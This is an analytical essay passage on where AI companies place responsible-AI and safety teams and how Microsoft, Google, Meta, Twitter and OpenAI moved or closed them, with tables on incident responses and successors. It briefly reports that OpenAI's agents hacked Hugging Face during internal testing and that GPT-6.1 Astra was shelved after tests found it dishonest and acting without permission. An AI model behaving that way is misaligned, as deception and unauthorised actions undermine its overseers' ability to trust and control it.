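| Bing | A user's complaint and OpenAI's advice to slow down | Microsoft's executives; the joint board's power is unclear | Users' reports and press coverage | 10 days | A looser limit on conversation length |
| Gemini | None known | Google's executives; the reviewers are unknown | Pictures shared online | 3 weeks | A six-month pause, then a new model |
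| GPT-4o | Testers' unease | OpenAI's decision-makers, whom it didn't name | Users' reactions and internal data | 2 days | The rollback and new tests |
| Meta's rules | Staff objections and an earlier press report | The departments that approved the rules, and senior executives | Questions from Reuters | Days after the questions; the rules' start date is unknown | Deleted passages, then wider limits for teenagers |
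| Grok | Nude images from an earlier tool | xAI's leadership | Press coverage, then regulators | About 2 weeks | Partial restrictions |

How quickly a company made its first change depended a lot on whether it had something it could easily switch off. OpenAI could return to an older model, Google could disable pictures of people, and Microsoft could end conversations early. None of these measures required fully understanding the fault. xAI could also have switched off image editing on the first day, so its slower response was a choice.

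These five cases are prominent because they became news, so they can't show how often reviews prevent harm. Suppose one company's reviewers examine 100 products with serious faults and fix 90 before launch, and journalists discover five of the ten they missed. Another company's reviewers examine ten such products and fix none, and journalists again discover five. The public would see five failures at each company, even though the second company's reviews are useless.

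Selection also makes the earlier warnings look more reliable than they may have been. After a scandal, journalists and lawyers search for anyone who saw it coming, and in a large company they often find someone. Nobody does the same for a launch that went well. If testers felt uneasy about 20 launches and five failed, all five failures would have had a warning, but 15 of the 20 warnings would have been false alarms. OpenAI could estimate its own false-alarm rate by checking its records for how often testers' unease preceded a real problem. Without such figures, the GPT-4o case is a good reason to investigate a tester's vague concern, but a weak reason to cancel every launch that prompts one.

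Like press coverage, the sample is also skewed toward failures that are easy to show, and it leaves out products that a company stopped before release. Outsiders know about GPT-6.1 Astra only because OpenAI chose to announce its decision.

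## Where teams sit in the company, and how they are moved or closed

On 6 March 2023, a month after releasing the Bing chatbot, Microsoft told the last members of its Ethics and Society team that it was closing the team. It said others in the company would carry on the work. Meta and OpenAI made similar claims after breaking up teams of their own. Such claims are sometimes true, depending on what the team did and whether its successors have the information, time and authority to do the same.

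### Four places to put a team

A company can put responsible-AI staff in a central office, in its product teams, in a research group, or in the legal and public affairs department. Researchers have rarely compared these arrangements directly, so the table relies on interviews with staff and on the incentives each arrangement creates.

| Place | Information | Independence | Budget | Access to executives |
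|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central office | Sees many products but often hears about each one late | Fairly strong, because product managers don't set its staff's pay | Its own, which is easy to cut | Good if its head is senior |
| Product team | Hears about plans and release dates early, but only for one product | Weak, because the specialist's manager also wants to launch | Part of the product's, so safe while the product does well | Through the product's managers |
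| Research group | Knows the models well but may not see the finished product | Strong until a result embarrasses the company | Depends on interest in work without quick returns | Through the head of research |
| Legal or public affairs | Hears about laws and complaints early, and about engineering late | Free of product targets, but also has to defend the company | Fairly safe, because legal duties continue | Often very good |

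A specialist on the team building a voice assistant may learn in the first week that all the training recordings are of Americans, while a central office might not find out until the team submits its forms. But the specialist's manager also answers for the launch date, and someone who has already delayed one launch may hesitate to delay another. Embedding specialists in product teams also scatters their expertise. If 30 specialists each work on one of a company's 100 products, at least 70 products have no specialist, and the one who understands child safety may be assigned to a spreadsheet program.

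Research groups can look for faults that no product manager has asked about. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when she and Buolamwini published the audit that found large errors in Microsoft's face-analysis software. A product specialist would have found it much harder to publish that result. But researchers mostly produce papers, which product teams can ignore.

In a legal department, legal privilege can keep some advice from company lawyers out of court. This lets the lawyers write frankly, but outsiders may never learn about a warning that executives ignored.

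A team's place in the company doesn't determine its power, however. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI is in the company's legal and government affairs group, under Brad Smith, yet it writes rules that product teams must follow and can decide disputes about sensitive uses. Microsoft also has embedded champions and a research arm, so it combines all four arrangements.

Banking offers some evidence that the rank of risk staff matters. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored American banks on how strong and independent their risk management was, partly by the chief risk officer's seniority and pay. Banks with high scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less risk of extreme losses during it. Careful banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers, and bad loans are much easier to count than most harms from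 AI. Still, the result fits what ethics staff say about needing a senior ally.

Moving a team disrupts its work even if the new place is better. Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganisations cut ethics workers off from the knowledge and relationships they depended on. A team that relies on such relationships for early notice of launches has to rebuild them after every move.

### Google's ethical-AI group, 2020–21

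Google's ethical-AI research group lost its leaders in a dispute over a research paper on large language models. Timnit Gebru, who led the group with Margaret Mitchell, left in December 2020 after refusing to withdraw the paper. She says Google fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation, because she had set conditions for staying.

In February 2021, Google put its responsible-AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak, to try to stabilise them (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). Croak was a vice-president of engineering, and according to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* she was to lead a new centre of expertise. The day after that news, Google fired Mitchell. It said she had broken its security rules by moving confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching old messages for evidence of how Google had treated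 Gebru. Samy Bengio, the research manager who oversaw both women, resigned in April.

In May, Croak said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that Google planned to double her organisation to 200 researchers over the following years. She also said Sundar Pichai had promised a larger budget for the staff who check products for harm.

So the work gained a more senior leader and the promise of more people and money in the same months that the original group lost both its heads and their manager. Google wasn't making general layoffs, and the dispute wasn't about a particular launch, although large language models were becoming important to its products. The hiring plan was good news for anyone who wanted more testing, but a researcher deciding whether to publish an unwelcome result would probably have paid more attention to what happened to Gebru and Mitchell.

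### Four teams in fifteen months

Between September 2022 and November 2023, Meta, Twitter and Microsoft closed four teams. All three companies were also cutting jobs generally.

Meta's Responsible Innovation team was the first to close. Its roughly two dozen engineers, ethicists and others worked with product teams and outside experts to look for possible harms in new products. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded the team. A spokesman, Eric Porterfield, said that Meta remained committed to the team's goals and that most of its members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, but they had no guarantee of new jobs. Two months later, Meta laid off 11,000 people, about 13 per cent of its staff. Cost-cutting is therefore a likely reason for the closure, and no public evidence links the closure to a product launch.

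Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, had studied bias in the company's photo previews. On 4 November 2022, a week after buying Twitter, Elon Musk laid off about half of its roughly 7,500 employees. The ethics team reportedly lost all but one of its members. Musk said there was no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Twitter's losses and change of owner explain the layoffs, but not why this team was cut so much more deeply than the rest of the staff.

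Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's principles. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Microsoft cut it to about seven in a reorganisation in October 2022, then closed it in March 2023 as part of a round of 10,000 layoffs. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of the October meeting, in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told staff that Kevin Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. When a team member asked him to reconsider, he replied that the pressures hadn't changed. He also said the team wasn't disappearing, because more of its work would happen inside product teams.

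This is the best evidence linking a launch to a closure, because an executive told staff at the time about the pressure. The layoffs explain much less about the closure. They covered just under 5 per cent of Microsoft's workforce, and the same percentage cut to a team of 30 would have removed one or two people. The team had also lost most of its members before the company announced the layoffs, mostly to other jobs at Microsoft.

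Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI. That office survived, with its Standard and its reviewers. But former members of Ethics and Society told Platformer that product staff often didn't know how to apply the office's principles, and that their own job had been to show them how. They had also warned that Bing's image generator could imitate living artists, and suggested blocking artists' names in requests. They said Microsoft began testing the generator publicly without blocking the names. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to their concerns. The Office of Responsible AI could take over writing the rules without taking over this practical design work.

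In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team, which dated from 2019. Most members went to the group that built generative-AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta gave no headcount. It said it wanted these staff closer to the development of its main products, and that they would still support responsible-AI work across the company. The transfer followed Meta's shift towards generative AI. Layoffs earlier that year had already shrunk the team, and Business Insider had reported that it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before putting its ideas into practice.

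### Google moves its teams towards the models

Google reorganised its responsible-AI teams more often than it closed them. Fortune (2023) reported that when Google merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind in April 2023, it left responsible AI in a separate division, Google Research, under James Manyika.

In January 2024, *Wired* reported that Google was splitting up a different group, Responsible Innovation, which checked projects against the company's AI principles and had carried out more than 500 reviews the year before. Most of its staff moved to trust and safety. In April, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible-AI teams in Google Research would move to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google also said it was investing more in testing by its central trust-and-safety team.

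In April, Google moved one set of specialists closer to the engineers who built the models and put another in a central team that could compare products. The changes came two months after Gemini's image generator failed in public. BNN Bloomberg (2024) thought the investment in trust and safety was meant to address the risks of consumer AI products by making one team accountable for them, and Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* reported the moves alongside the Gemini controversy. Neither had direct evidence of Google's motives, but the timing suggests that a bad launch can also bring testers more money.

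### OpenAI's safety and ethics staff

OpenAI had broken up several safety teams before 2026. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team to study how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team ten months later, after both its leaders resigned, and said it was integrating the work into its other research. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power.

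The mission alignment team, which promoted the company's aim of making AI benefit everyone, was much smaller. OpenAI created it in September 2024 and disbanded it in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its seven members moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". A spokesperson described the change as routine. By August, Achiam had left OpenAI too.

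OpenAI made larger changes in July 2026, when it brought its safety and research teams closer together, saying that safety staff needed a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left during the reorganisation, and The Free Press Journal (2026) found no stated disagreement over safety behind his departure. Around the same time, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during internal testing.

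#### The preparedness team

The preparedness team was OpenAI's main frontier-safety team and also designed ways to contain the risks it found. In mid-August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team*, senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost their job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its planned stock-market flotation.

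OpenAI then disputed the report. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. Constantin acknowledged that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article.

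Both sides say that different people lead the work on each subject, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. The disagreement matters if nobody below Jain is responsible for considering the risks together. Suppose a model is fairly good at hacking and fairly good at designing dangerous experiments. Each specialist might judge the risk in their own subject acceptable, although someone could use the model to break into an automated laboratory and run such an experiment there. Jain could catch this, but she has many other duties. Minutes of the leaders' joint meetings, or a record of who signed the combined assessment, would show whether a team still existed in practice.

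Testing continued after July. OpenAI published its preliminary findings on Astra's hacking ability in August, although staff had probably done much of that work before the reorganisation. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because safety tests found that the model was dishonest and acted without permission. That decision suggests the reorganisation did not end OpenAI's safety work. But those faults weren't among the preparedness team's main subjects, so the decision is poor evidence about whether OpenAI now tests for biological or cyber risks as thoroughly as before.

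#### The head of ethics

Chloé Bakalar joined OpenAI as AI ethics lead in August 2025, after six years of similar work at Meta, and left in July 2026 without an announcement. The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reported her departure the next month. Someone familiar with the role told the newspaper that she had been OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and that nobody had replaced her. She worked on ethical approaches to developing models, people's interactions with AI, and machine consciousness. Her work was closer to a responsible-AI team's than the preparedness team's was.

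OpenAI replied that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams worked on it. Bakalar declined to comment on leaving, but she had recently told a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that nobody should be the only "moral centre" of an AI developer. Her remark is a good argument against having just one ethicist, but it is at least as much a reason to hire a second as to have none.

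Her departure also came during a wider turnover of executives. Fortune (2026) listed people who had left since April, including the heads of the Sora video app, the science programme and enterprise sales, and the chief executive of applications. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported the safety and ethics departures alongside changes in sales leadership. With so many executives leaving, the departures of Heidecke and Bakalar don't by themselves show that OpenAI was pushing out safety staff. The decision not to replace Bakalar is more informative, because that was the company's choice, whatever her reasons for leaving.

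### From DeepMind to global affairs

In late August 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google was moving a DeepMind responsibility unit of roughly 90 people into global affairs, which runs the company's lobbying and public policy. The unit tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically, so it does some of the work of both a frontier-safety team and a responsible-AI team. The move was part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

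When Google moved DeepMind's AI responsibility team, staff told managers that they would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to move to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a worry that the unit would become worse at detecting threats. These outlets relied on the *Journal*, which had seen the internal email announcing the move, so they don't independently confirm its account. Google responded that working closer together would help its responsibility teams shape safety across models and products.

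DeepMind itself was losing some independence. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), a message to Google staff on 5 August, had announced a change in the laboratory's leadership, with Demis Hassabis moving to a role focused on science and long-term strategy. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from DeepMind's base in London to Google's headquarters in California. This consolidation may therefore be a better explanation for the transfer of the responsibility unit than any dispute about safety.

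Google moved specialists into DeepMind in 2024 to put them near the models, then moved specialists out two years later so they would be closer to other specialists. Both reasons are sensible, so outsiders can learn little about a reorganisation's effect from the reason a company gives for it.

Global affairs isn't necessarily a bad place for this work. The Responsible Innovation group that reviewed over 500 projects in 2023 also belonged to it, through Google's compliance office. But reviewing a written proposal requires much less access than testing an unfinished model. The change may matter little if the 90 people can still test early versions of Gemini and take their findings to the forum that approves releases, but they will probably test later if they have to ask the Gemini team for access each time. The risk of biased reporting also depends on the subject. A lobbyist has little to gain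 from hiding a nuclear risk that would alarm everyone, but may well prefer that a study of chatbots and loneliness stay unpublished while legislators debate a bill on companion chatbots.

### New and larger teams

Closures attract more attention than hiring, partly because people who lose their jobs have a reason to talk to reporters. A list of closures can therefore make a growing field seem to be shrinking.

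Microsoft has published the clearest figures. In May 2023, two months after the company closed Ethics and Society, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. Microsoft's transparency report a year later gave a total of more than 400, over half of them full-time. On these figures, the full-time staff grew by more than 70, over twice the size of the closed team at its peak. Microsoft decides whom to count, and someone who checks filters doesn't replace a designer who questions whether a product should exist. But the figures contradict the idea that Microsoft gave up on responsible AI in 2023.

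The closed teams were small by comparison. At their largest, Meta's Responsible Innovation team, Microsoft's Ethics and Society team and OpenAI's mission alignment team had about 60 people combined, and many of them kept jobs at the same companies.

The Financial Times reports that AI developers have hired more ethicists and philosophers as their models have become more powerful and humanlike. OpenAI set up its preparedness team in 2023, the same year Microsoft and Meta each closed a team. But new teams can be short-lived. The superalignment team lasted ten months and the mission alignment team less than a year and a half, barely long enough to follow a large product from design to release. A count of new teams is therefore more informative if it also shows how many still exist two years later.

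### Whether spreading the work keeps it alive

If a company has really spread a team's work across the company, a named person should now be responsible for it, the tests should still run, they should have money or staff time, and any power the team had over releases should have passed to someone else. The table applies these criteria to the closures and transfers.

| Team | Named successor | Tests | Budget or staff | Power over releases |
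|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google ethical AI, 2021 | Marian Croak | Research continued | Google promised increases | No sign-off known before or after |
| Meta Responsible Innovation, 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Most staff expected to stay at Meta | No sign-off known |
| Twitter machine-learning ethics, 2022 | Unknown | Unlikely to have continued with one person | Almost all staff gone | No sign-off known |
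| Microsoft Ethics and Society, 2023 | Office of Responsible AI | Company-wide testing grew; design help may have shrunk | Total staff grew | The office kept its sign-off rules |
| Meta Responsible AI, 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Most staff moved to generative AI | Little autonomy even before |
| OpenAI preparedness, 2026 | Saachi Jain and subject leaders | Continued | Unknown; no job losses reported | Formal decision still with the chief executive |
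| Google DeepMind responsibility, 2026 | Global affairs | Moved with the team | About 90 people moved | Role in release decisions unclear |

The claim that the work continues is most convincing for Microsoft, which still had its central office, written rules and reviewers after the closure. It is least convincing for Twitter, where almost nobody remained to do the work. Outsiders can't tell whether the work of Meta's two closed teams continued. Meta's later record isn't reassuring, since its chatbot rules passed through several departments in 2025 with the passages about children intact, but nobody can show that either team would have caught those passages.

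Few of these teams had formal power over releases. When a company closes an advisory team, the official release process can look the same as before, because the team was never part of it. The company loses the team's informal work, such as a designer noticing a problem in a meeting or a researcher repeatedly asking about an old one.

Supporters of embedding are right that a separate team can lead others, such as engineers, to assume that fairness is somebody else's job. Embedding also deals with the late notice that ethics staff complained about in 2023, because a specialist who helps write the code can prevent faults that a central office could only report.

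Critics of embedding reply that people can easily drop work when responsibility for it is shared by everyone. A product manager judged on growth will reasonably spend the week on growth. Embedded staff may also see their jobs change gradually. A fairness specialist who joins a generative-AI team might spend one month helping with a late launch, then another, until fairness takes up an afternoon a week. The fairness work would have shrunk without anyone deciding to end it, and newspapers would not report the change.

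Headcounts can hide this loss. Suppose a company closes a team of 20 full-time specialists and announces that 60 people in its product teams now work on responsible AI. If each spends 10 per cent of their time on it, the work has fallen by 70 per cent, from 20 full-time equivalents to six, even though the number of people has tripled. Companies that say they have spread the work should publish hours or full-time equivalents, as Microsoft partly did by counting full-time staff separately.

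Embedding specialists in product teams works best as an addition to a central team. The central team can keep the rules consistent, notice when two products share a fault, and take disputes to an executive. The embedded specialists find out early what the engineers are planning. It also helps if the central team, not the product manager, decides the specialists' pay and promotion, so that their raises don't depend on the launch.
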